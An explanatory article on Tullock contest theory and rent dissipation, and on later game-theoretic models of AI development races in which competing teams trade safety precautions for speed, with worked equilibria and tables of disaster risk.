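# Tullock contests and rent-seeking models of AI races

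## Before AI: Tullock's contest and the cost of competing for a prize

A Tullock contest is a game in which several rivals spend effort on a single prize, and each one's chance of winning rises with its share of the total effort. The losers do not recover what they spent. The economist Gordon Tullock devised the game to study lobbying, and other economists have since applied it to lawsuits, election campaigns, advertising, wars and patent races. Researchers now also use it and closely related games in formal models of AI developers who can gain speed by giving up safety, to study how much safety competition removes. Much of the mathematics comes from earlier work on how much of a prize's value competitors use up trying to win it.

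### Rent-seeking

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists who tried to measure the harm from monopolies and tariffs kept finding that it was tiny. Two estimates for monopoly in the United States were 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock 1967, reprinted 2008) argued that these studies ignored what firms spend on winning and defending a privilege. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) illustrates this with a firm that would earn $100 as a monopolist and can force its rivals out by investing $99. After the investment, its accounts show a profit of only $1, so the monopoly looks almost harmless. Three journals rejected the 1967 paper, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that its argument was already well known.

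Krueger (1974) named rent-seeking seven years later in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*. A rent is the extra income a privilege brings its holder, and rent-seeking is the effort to obtain one. Krueger's main case was the import licence. Where officials allotted licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could rationally build capacity it did not need in order to qualify for more licences. She estimated all such rents in India at 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, and rents from import licences alone in Turkey at about 15 percent of national product in 1968. She acknowledged that both figures are rough, and they measure the value of the rents, not what people spent competing for them.

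Rent dissipation is the share of a prize's value that competitors together spend trying to win it. Much of the early literature put this share at 100 percent, on the assumption that people keep competing until there is nothing left to gain. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2008), Tullock objected that the share need not be 100 percent, because the average and marginal costs of effort can differ. Calculating the true share requires modeling the contest explicitly as a game.

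### The contest and its equilibrium

The core of the game is a contest success function, a formula that turns the efforts of all competitors into each one's probability of winning. Tullock's version, the ratio form, is

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

where x_i is the spending of competitor i and n is the number of competitors. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness: how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At r = 1 the contest is a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket. At r = 2, spending twice as much as a rival gives odds of four to one. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, describe the exponent as a measure of noise. As it falls towards zero the outcome becomes a plain lottery that nobody's effort can influence.

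If the prize is worth V, competitor i can expect V·p_i − x_i. The solution that economists look for is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. To find it, write S for the sum in the denominator. A competitor should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar's worth of winning chances:

V · r · x_i^(r−1) · (S − x_i^r) / S² = 1

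Identical competitors will, in a symmetric equilibrium, all spend the same amount x. Then S equals n·x^r, the term in brackets equals (n−1)·x^r, and nearly all the powers of x cancel:

rV(n−1) / (n²x) = 1, and therefore x = rV(n−1)/n²

All n competitors together spend rV(n−1)/n, so rent dissipation is r(n−1)/n.

If the prize is worth 100 and r = 1, two competitors spend 25 each, or half the prize in total. Five competitors spend only 16 each, but their total is 80. With r = 2, two competitors spend 50 each, so their total equals the prize. Dissipation rises with both the number of competitors and decisiveness, but at r = 1 total spending only approaches 100 as competitors are added and never reaches it.

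None of this spending helps the competitors as a group. The two competitors who spend 25 each have an even chance of winning. They would have the same chance if they spent 1 each, and together they would keep 48 more. But if one of them spent only 1, the other could spend very little and be almost certain to win.

The formula fails once r exceeds n/(n−1), which is 2 for two competitors and 1.25 for five. Above that threshold, each competitor's expected gain in the symmetric solution, V/n minus its spending, is negative. With two competitors, V = 100 and r = 3, the formula gives spending of 75 each, or 150 in total, and an expected loss of 25 each. Either competitor could do better by spending nothing. Researchers nevertheless argued for years over whether total spending in such contests exceeds the value of the prize.

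*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that two players together spend no more than the prize is worth, on average. When the contest's exponent r is above 2, the players randomise their bids. In one of the paper's small examples, the prize is worth 3, bids must be whole numbers and r = 3. Each player bids 0 with probability 1/7, and 1 or 2 with probability 3/7 each. Their expected total spending is about 86 percent of the prize. If both bid 2, they spend 4 on a prize worth 3, but neither player loses money on average, because each can always bid zero.

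As r approaches infinity, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins and everyone still pays. When two players compete for a prize of 100, each picks an amount at random between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely. Together they spend 100 on average, and more than 100 half of the time.

In *Efficient Rent-Seeking: Chronicle of an Intellectual Quagmire*, Lockard and Tullock (2001) still treated the question as open. They wrote that total investment might be much less than the prize or much more, and invited readers to solve the paradox. In equilibrium, average total spending can be much less than the prize, but it cannot exceed the prize for any number of players, because each player can choose to bid nothing.

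### In the laboratory

Baye and colleagues report an early test of whether people play anything like the equilibrium. In 1989 Millner and Pratt had pairs of subjects compete for a prize of $8, using laboratory money that converted at ten to the dollar. With r = 1, each subject spends $2 in equilibrium. The subjects spent $2.24 on average over 146 observations, 12 percent more than the equilibrium amount, so each pair dissipated an average of 56 percent of the prize rather than the predicted 50 percent. A follow-up by the same experimenters suggested that attitudes to risk could explain the excess.

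In the second treatment, with r = 3, the gap was much larger and in the other direction. Millner and Pratt used the formula above to predict spending of $6 each, or 150 percent of the prize in total, but over 100 observations the subjects spent an average of only $3.34 each, or 84 percent in total. Baye and colleagues pointed out that $6 was never an equilibrium and that 84 percent fits the randomised one. However, they could compare the result only with a permitted range of average spending, rather than a single predicted number, because exact solutions took too much computing time for prizes of more than about 15 units and the experiment's prize was 80.

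This single experiment with small stakes supports the idea that people respond to the structure of a contest roughly as the theory predicts, and that in the simplest case they spend somewhat too much. Applying the 12 percent figure to firms or governments would be unwise.

### Ratio or difference

The ratio form has an awkward property, to which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, drew attention. A competitor who spends nothing loses for certain to a rival who spends a cent. Peace is therefore impossible: if both sides spend nothing, either of them can jump from an even chance to certain victory at almost no cost. Yet countries do sometimes surrender without losing everything, and rivals do sometimes leave each other alone. Hirshleifer proposed a difference form, in which the odds depend on the gap between the two efforts:

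p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp[k(x_2 − x_1)])

Here k is the decisiveness parameter. The two forms can give quite different answers for the same efforts, for example when r = 1 and k = 0.04.

| Efforts of the two sides | Higher spender's chance, ratio form | Higher spender's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 100% | 60% |
| 10 and 20 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 and 40 | 67% | 69% |
| 110 and 120 | 52% | 60% |

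The equilibria differ even more. With a prize of 100 and k = 0.04, the first unit either side spends raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth one unit, and later units are worth less. It is therefore an equilibrium for both sides to spend nothing, which gives each an expected payoff of 50. Under the ratio form with r = 1, each side spends 25 and has an expected payoff of 25.

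Hirshleifer also considered rivals who value the prize unequally, one at 400 and the other at 100. In the difference form, again with k = 0.04, the side that values the prize more spends about 66, while the other spends nothing but still has a 7 percent chance of winning. In the ratio form with r = 1, they spend 64 and 16, and the weaker side wins one time in five. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extended the analysis to any number of players and found that with high or intermediate noise, at most one player spends anything. With little noise, some players randomise their spending, and there can be many different equilibria. So the difference form does not guarantee peace, but allows it when a small lead counts for little.

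Which form is right depends on what one assumes about the contest. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, set out the assumptions as axioms. Under the key axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, the contest between any two competitors depends only on their own efforts. One further axiom separates the two forms, and *New contest success functions* (2014) gives the usual names for its two versions. Under scale invariance, multiplying everybody's effort by the same number changes nobody's chances, which leads to the ratio form. Under translation invariance, adding the same amount to everybody's effort changes nobody's chances, which leads to the difference form. In the table, doubling efforts of 10 and 20 to 20 and 40 leaves the ratio column unchanged, and adding 100 to each, for 110 and 120, leaves the difference column unchanged.

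The contest can also be interpreted in terms of luck. Jia and colleagues review derivations in which each side's performance combines effort and chance, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution of luck, the result is the ratio form if luck multiplies effort, and with another distribution it is the difference form if luck adds to effort. The ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort. A modeller choosing between them has to decide whether a lead of 10 means the same thing between small competitors as between large ones.

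### Why research races fit the ratio form

A more direct argument for the ratio form applies to research and development. Suppose each team's breakthrough arrives at random at a constant rate. In any short interval, a team's chance of success is its rate times the length of the interval. If some team succeeds in that interval, the chance that it was a particular team is that team's rate divided by the sum of all the rates, because the length cancels. This holds for every interval, so it holds for the whole race.

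A team with a rate of 0.2 a year will therefore beat one with a rate of 0.1 two times out of three. Adding a third team with a rate of 0.1 would cut their chances to a half and a quarter, but the odds between the original two would stay at two to one, as Skaperdas's key axiom requires. If each team's rate equals its spending raised to the power r, Tullock's formula gives each team's chance of winning.

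Economists had used this structure in patent-race models since the 1970s, including Loury's in 1979. In 2003, Baye and Hoppe worked out when patent races and Tullock contests are equivalent. As Jia and colleagues summarise it, a patent race for a fixed prize becomes strategically the same game as a Tullock contest when the discount rate approaches zero, provided that r is no higher than 1 and the prize is not too large. With a positive discount rate, an extra constant appears in the denominator and lowers everyone's expected gain, since a later prize is worth less. Baye and Hoppe also covered tournaments in which the best design wins rather than the first. In these, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the experiments run.

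The limit on r comes from assuming that each extra dollar raises a team's rate of discovery by less than the last, and it keeps dissipation below 100 percent. The derivation therefore doesn't support describing a research race as extremely decisive, with a slight lead in spending all but settling the outcome. It also makes the strong assumption that the rate of discovery is constant over time, so a team that has worked for five years without success is no closer to the goal than on its first day. That may fit the search for a compound that is found by luck, but it fits poorly with a project that builds steadily on its own earlier results.

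Even where the formula fits, the plain contest is a poor model of a race to build AI. Each competitor chooses only how much to spend. The prize is worth the same however it is won, and a loser loses only what it spent. Society loses at most what the competitors spend, and in a research race part of that spending may not be wasted, because it brings the discovery forward. Competitors can't win sooner by being careless, and none of their choices affects the risk of a disaster.

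## "Racing to the Precipice": AI teams that trade safety for speed, 2013–2016

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which carelessness helps a team win, and a careless winner can bring disaster on everyone. The teams spend nothing and decide only how careful to be. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the paper as an eight-page technical report, and a journal version appeared in 2016.

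### The model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losing teams chose.

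A team receives 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system succeeds. Enmity, e, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds safely. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

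µ is the largest possible gap in capability between teams, and full safety lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops all precautions will beat any fully careful rival, however capable. If µ is 10, cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

### What the teams choose

How much safety a team gives up depends on what it knows when it chooses. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for no information (no team knows any team's capability, even its own), private information (each team knows only its own) and public information (each team knows every team's capability).

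With no information, the teams are all in the same position, so suppose that they all choose the same safety level s. Each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind the best of its rivals. The probability of that is ε/µ, whatever the number of teams. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains the difference, se, when it takes the win. The expected gain is therefore ε·se/µ. Against this, the team's own system has become more dangerous by ε, which matters if the team would have won anyway. That costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

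se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With private information, a team of capability x chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1 this is x/2. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1. The stronger team still wins, by 0.4 to 0.1. Weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win. The extra danger counts only if they do, so it costs them little, while each cut in safety still gives them a chance of overtaking somebody.

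With public information, only the two most capable teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. The runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because it values the leader's victory at half of 0.4, or 0.2.

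### How much safety competition removes

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. With two teams and µ = 1, the stronger team's capability averages 2/3 and its lead averages 1/3. At e = 1, the private-information rule sets the winner's safety at half its capability, and the public-information rule sets it equal to the lead. The winner's safety therefore averages 1/3 under both rules, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent. At e = 0.5, the private-information rule divides capability by 1.5, so safety averages 0.44 and the risk is 56 percent. The public-information rule doubles the lead but caps safety at 1, so safety averages 0.58 and the risk is 42 percent.

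The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, µ and e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, µ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Competition accounts for all of this risk. The only drawback of precautions is that they set a team back in the race, and if every team chose full safety, the most capable one would still win. Teams that chose jointly would therefore all choose s = 1. Safety underinvestment, the gap between the safety competitors choose separately and the safety they would choose jointly, therefore equals the probability of disaster in this model. Two teams with µ = 1, e = 1 and no information can each expect a payoff of 0.25, but each could expect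 0.5 if both chose full safety. The two competitors in Tullock's contest have the same problem, since they would keep the same odds if both spent less.

### What raises and lowers the risk

The risk falls as µ rises, because cutting corners then brings less advantage. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, and that the most anyone could do was steer research towards approaches in which taking risks helps little. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) warns that if developers publish their source code and algorithms, more of them will be close to the state of the art and the gaps between them will be smaller. In the model's terms, n rises and µ falls. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test once the rest of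 the system works. A developer with a long lead can spend the six months and stay ahead, but in a close race the delay would let a less careful developer take the lead.

Lower enmity also reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues considered enmity easier to influence. They suggested building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the model to study a more formal method, in which developers pledge part of any enormous future profits to good causes. One of their examples has two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 and public information, which gives a 23 percent risk of disaster. If both teams pledge the entire prize, neither loses anything when the other wins, so both choose full safety. Both are also better off if they value the donations at least 60 percent as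 much as keeping the prize. The weak point is enforcement because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company that has won such a prize might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

A team's enmity, e, can reflect its fear of disaster as well as its hostility to rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists as an advance of its own model that the harm from a disaster can exceed the value of winning. The 2013 payoffs already allow for this. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −9. Adding 9 to each value and dividing by 10 gives 1, 0.9 and 0, without changing any of the team's choices. These are the payoffs of a team with e = 0.1, so in the model a team that greatly fears disaster behaves like one that mildly dislikes its rivals.

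Two teams with little enmity are very careful when they have no information, but much less so when they have private information. With µ = 1 and e = 0.1, their risk is 39 percent with private information and 10 percent with public information. The private-information risk never drops below a third, even as enmity approaches zero. A weak team could withdraw by choosing full safety, but that would let any weaker rival win with a more dangerous system. So it remains in the race and reduces safety to stay ahead. This is probably the least realistic result in the model, since two teams with so little enmity would have strong reason to talk, which the model doesn't allow.

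More teams usually mean more danger. Going from two teams to five at µ = 1 and e = 1 raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent with no information, and from 67 to 83 percent with public information, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams alone. With private information, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only teams of low capability take risks and the best of many teams is less likely to be weak. This matters little in practice, since at e = 0.5 five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 percent.

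### The claim about information

"Racing to the Precipice" attracted most attention for the claim, stated without qualification in its abstract, that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Its formulas support only part of this claim. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private or public information, and it is strictly safer whenever competition reduces safety at all in the no-information case. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on µ and e. At µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is higher with public information, at 42 percent compared with 33 percent. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, as Armstrong and colleagues point out in the body of the report, it is lower with public information, at 42 percent compared with 56 percent.

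"Racing to the Precipice" finds that public information is much more dangerous than private information when µ, the importance of capability, is large. With private information, a dangerous winner must be a weak one, so every team must be weak at once. The probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ as µ grows, where n is the number of teams. With public information, danger only requires the two best teams to be close together, and the probability of that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ.

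Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information about their capabilities when both µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. But they added that secrecy can hinder the trust that lowers enmity. Nobody can choose the no-information case, which requires teams to be ignorant even of their own capability, and such ignorance ends as a field makes progress. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

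### The assumptions

In the abstract of the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) make the model's lessons conditional on its results persisting in more realistic models. Four of the model's simplifications matter most.

Full safety is the obvious joint choice in the 2013 model because the only drawback of precautions is that a team loses ground to its rivals. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race over many rounds, safety procedures directly reduce a team's payoff as well as slowing it down. Teams acting together might then also choose less than full safety, so competition would not account for all of the risk. The 2013 model is therefore better for showing the direction of competition's effect on safety than for estimating how much of a real risk comes from competition.

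Each team also chooses its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others. But teams that can respond to cuts in safety can also respond to restraint, which a model with a single move cannot include. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed of development at every date, and for some levels of danger there is both an equilibrium in which they race and one in which they slow down together.

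The model assumes that only the winning team can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that a team whose careless system came first would by definition have won. That defence holds if the danger begins with the first finished system, but not if development itself is dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give an example from another field, the deadly anthrax outbreak that a Soviet biological weapons laboratory caused in Sverdlovsk. If losing teams can also do harm, the model leaves out part of the risk, and its exception for large numbers of teams with private information looks even weaker.

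Finally, in the model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because research involves luck and a less capable team sometimes makes the discovery first. In contest terms, decisiveness is infinite, as in the all-pay auction, whereas Tullock's ratio form with a moderate exponent gives the weaker side a real chance. The assumption matters most for the claim about information. When teams have no information about capabilities, their uncertainty has a similar effect to luck, so a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning only slightly. When capabilities are public, nothing is left to chance, and the same cut can decide the race between two nearly level teams. Some of the danger that the model attributes to information therefore comes from assuming that the highest score always wins, and Emery-Xu and colleagues narrowed the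 claim when they allowed for luck.

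## Contest functions enter AI race models, 2018–2025

Tullock's contest and "Racing to the Precipice" each leave out something that the other includes.

| | Tullock's contest | "Racing to the Precipice" |
|---|---|---|
| What each competitor chooses | How much to spend | How careful to be |
| What the choice costs | The money, win or lose | A more dangerous system, which matters only if its owner wins |
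| What decides the winner | Chance, at odds that depend on spending | The highest score, with certainty |
| What society can lose | At most what the competitors spend | Everything, if the winner's system causes a disaster |

Between 2018 and 2025, economists and political scientists combined parts of the two in several ways.

### Who enters the race

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, applied a contest model to teams trying to build an AI as generally capable as a human. A journal version followed in 2020. If team i spends x_i and its rival spends x_j, the team's chance of success is

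p_i = a_i · x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j)

This is Tullock's formula at r = 1 with two additions, and it allows both teams to fail. The ceiling a_i is the best chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b_i measures how hard the research is.

The main result is that only the most competitive teams take part. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a and b are both 0.5 for each team, and a unit of effort costs the first team 0.25 and the second 0.4. Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team maximises its chance of winning by spending as much as it can without expecting a loss. The first team therefore spends 1.5 units, which cost it 0.375 and give it a 37.5 percent chance of winning. The second team stays out because, against that much effort, each unit would cost it 0.4 and bring it less than 0.25 in expected winnings.

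This depends heavily on what the teams want. If the first team maximised profit instead, it would spend about 0.47 units. The second team would then enter and spend about 0.28, and together they would spend half of what the first team had spent alone.

Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of serious rivals would probably stay small, and noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. They also proposed a tax on the winner that rises with the danger of its system. But their teams choose only how much to spend, so the model does not predict how much safety a given number of rivals would give up.

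### Tullock's formula with the 2013 payoffs

A simple illustration brings safety back in. Keep the payoffs of "Racing to the Precipice" and its assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Give all n teams the same capability, so that only precautions and luck separate them. A team's speed is then the safety it gives up, 1 − s, and the ratio form turns speed into a chance of winning:

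p_i = (1 − s_i)^r / [(1 − s_1)^r + … + (1 − s_n)^r]

Suppose that every team chooses the same safety level s, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε·r(n−1)/(n²(1−s)). Taking a win from a rival is worth se, as before. Against this, the team's own system becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins, and so with probability 1/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

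se · r(n−1)/(n²(1−s)) = 1/n, and therefore s = n/(n + re(n−1))

When decisiveness (r) and enmity (e) both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 33 percent for two teams and 44 percent for five. Raising r to 2 while e stays at 1 increases the two-team risk to 50 percent. Decisiveness and enmity appear only as a product, so halving either one lowers the risk by the same amount. As decisiveness grows without limit, safety falls to zero. "Racing to the Precipice" also predicts zero safety for teams that know they are equally capable.

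The upper limit on r in Tullock's contest does not apply here, because a losing team suffers no penalty for carelessness and so no team gains by dropping out. Competition can therefore remove almost all safety.

### Luck in the 2013 model

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept more of the original model. Two states differ in capability, and each state's score is its capability minus its safety level. Hirshleifer's difference form converts the gap between the scores into a probability of winning, and k again stands for decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at k = 2, 65 percent at k = 6 and 88 percent at k = 20. In the limit as k goes to infinity, the state with the higher score always wins, and the model reproduces the results of Armstrong and colleagues.

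Risk usually rises with decisiveness because cutting safety then raises the chance of winning by more. For two states that know they are equally capable, balancing gain against loss as above gives s = 2/(ek), or full safety if ek is 2 or less. At e = 0.9, both states are fully safe at k = 2, but their safety level falls to 0.37 at k = 6 and 0.11 at k = 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that under no information and private information, risk always rises with decisiveness unless risk is zero. For public information, they proved only that risk is higher in an infinitely decisive race than in one decided by luck alone. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply, then declines slightly once decisiveness passes about 20.

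The level of risk depends a good deal on the choice between the ratio and difference forms. With two equal teams and e = 1, r = 1 in the ratio form and k = 3 in the difference form both give a risk of 33 percent. Halving decisiveness lowers the risk to 20 percent in the ratio form and to zero in the difference form. Under the ratio form, full safety is never an equilibrium while there is any enmity, because a team that cut safety even slightly would be certain to beat a fully careful rival. Hirshleifer doubted the ratio form as a model of conflict because of this same property, which is also a reason not to take the 33 percent too literally.

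Luck also changes the claim about information. When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically. Low decisiveness makes the close races much less dangerous, because a small cut in safety no longer determines the winner. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks without knowing how far behind they are. The gap between winner and loser is typically wider in these races, so a moderate fall in decisiveness has little effect on the odds of winning, and states become careful more slowly as decisiveness falls.

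Public information is therefore safer than private information except in very decisive races. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, for example, public information becomes more dangerous when decisiveness exceeds 6. The two risks eventually converge, and the 2013 formulas put both at 49.5 percent in the limit of infinite decisiveness. If enmity and µ are low enough, public information is safer even in that limit.

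Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments expected success. The United States later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the war had also intensified in those years, so rising enmity would explain it equally well.

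Their example for private information is the missile race of the 1950s. The United States built quickly because it believed it was far behind the Soviet Union. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This shows that a state can race hard because it wrongly believes it is behind. The example is weaker evidence about safety, since missile counts measure only how fast a state built.

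In an extension, the loser's precautions also affect the danger, as they would if both states ran risky tests during the race. If the winner's and loser's safety levels count equally, then with no information, infinite decisiveness and the same µ and e as before, each state's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the risk rises from 20 to 56 percent. A state's precautions now partly serve to make a rival's victory safer, which a hostile state values very little.

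### When any player can endanger everyone

In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the danger depends entirely on the least careful player, whether or not that player wins. Each of n players chooses x, how loosely to restrain its technology, up to some maximum. Looser restraints make the technology stronger but also bring it closer to a threshold beyond which it destroys everyone. The threshold is the same for all players, and none of them knows where it lies. Polborn's opening example is the wartime fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Whether a bomb of a given power would do so was a question of physics, with the same answer for Germany and the United States.

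Let F be the probability that the loosest player's x reaches the threshold. A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, losing safely is worth 0, and winning is worth V. Player i's expected payoff is

(1 − F) · V · x_i^r / (x_1^r + … + x_n^r) − F

A player that is more restrained than its most reckless rival can match that rival without adding danger, since F already depends on the rival. Doing so raises its chance of winning, so it always does. All players therefore match the most reckless one, even those that care little about winning. Maximal recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because once one player has dropped all restraint, the others cannot reduce the danger by keeping theirs.

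A safer equilibrium can exist alongside this one if no player wants to go beyond the common level. The player that values the prize most has the strongest temptation, so V now stands for that player's prize. A safer equilibrium requires

rV(n−1) / (n(n+V)) ≤ survival elasticity

where the survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1 percent. The left side grows with decisiveness. If r is high enough, only maximal recklessness remains, however little the players value the prize compared with their own survival.

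Polborn works through a case in which the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. In the safest equilibrium, the two sides of the condition are equal. With V = 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives these risks:

| Decisiveness | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| r = 3 | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| r = 30 | 42% | 32% |

A decisiveness of 30 is extreme, since a player 5 percent stronger than its only rival wins 81 percent of the time. Each of the two players in that case expects a payoff of −0.39, but could expect 0.05 if both kept to a completely safe level.

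The five-player figures are slightly too low because the formula rules out only tiny increases in x. At r = 30 and a risk of 32 percent, one of the five players could loosen its restraints by 5 percent and gain overall, since its chance of winning would rise from 20 to 52 percent while the risk would rise only to 33.6 percent. Polborn's full condition covers increases of any size. If the players have room to loosen their restraints that far, applying it raises the five-player risks to about 4.7 and 38 percent. The two-player risks don't change and are still higher.

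All these percentages describe the best equilibrium, and the game doesn't guarantee that players reach it. Polborn cites an argument by Hirshleifer that players in such games will naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and adds that only the best one survives if they move in sequence. That seems optimistic for rivals that can't observe each other's precautions.

### Why the models disagree about extra competitors

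Going from two competitors to five raises the risk from 33 to 44 percent in the combined illustration but lowers it in Polborn's model. The results differ because what a competitor loses by cutting safety is different in the two models. The benefit of cutting safety shrinks in the same way in both, since a small gain in speed improves a competitor's chance of winning less when there are more rivals.

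| | Two competitors | Five competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of winning from 1 percent more speed, at r = 1 | 0.25 points | 0.16 points |
| Expected loss per unit of added risk, if only the winner's risk counts | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Expected loss per unit of added risk, if any player can end the game for all and V = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

When only the winner's risk counts, a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. The expected harm to the team from carelessness falls by 60 percent while the benefit falls by 36 percent, so carelessness becomes more attractive. When any player can end the game for everyone, adding rivals hardly changes the expected harm. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". The benefit still falls, so each player becomes more careful.

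Polborn's result needs two further conditions. The first is that no player values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. If V = 10 and r = 1, the risk rises from 29 percent with two players to 35 percent with five, because a player would then lose mainly its expected winnings in a catastrophe, and these shrink as rivals join.

The other condition is the shared threshold, which makes five equally reckless players no more dangerous than one. If each player's technology could instead fail independently, the risks would accumulate. With V = 0.1 and r = 1, each player would choose the same level of restraint as before, which means a risk of 2.3 percent per player with two players and 1.5 percent with five. The total risk would then be 4.6 percent with two players and 7.5 percent with five. AI development probably involves both shared dangers, such as a flaw in a training method that every company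 uses, and independent ones, such as a security failure at a single company. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also increases the danger.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, compared independent risks with the case in which only the winner's risk counts. Their players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. As in Tullock's contest, losers don't recover what they spent. The model has no simple solution, so Jensen and colleagues computed equilibria for many combinations of values and reported patterns across them rather than theorems.

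Under both assumptions about risk, more expensive computing makes two identical players safer only if scaling up spending on both performance and safety raises performance faster than safety. A large enough subsidy to one player also brings the risk close to zero under both assumptions, because the rival can no longer keep up and the subsidized player can afford to spend heavily on safety. Smaller subsidies can increase the risk by pushing the other player to neglect safety.

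The two assumptions lead to different advice when one player greatly overestimates how easy safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more cautious player is better, provided the two players' beliefs are far enough apart. If the risks are independent, this does not hold in general, presumably because an overconfident player remains dangerous even when it loses.

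## The models and experiments of 2026: how much safety is lost and what restores it

### A fixed budget for speed and safety

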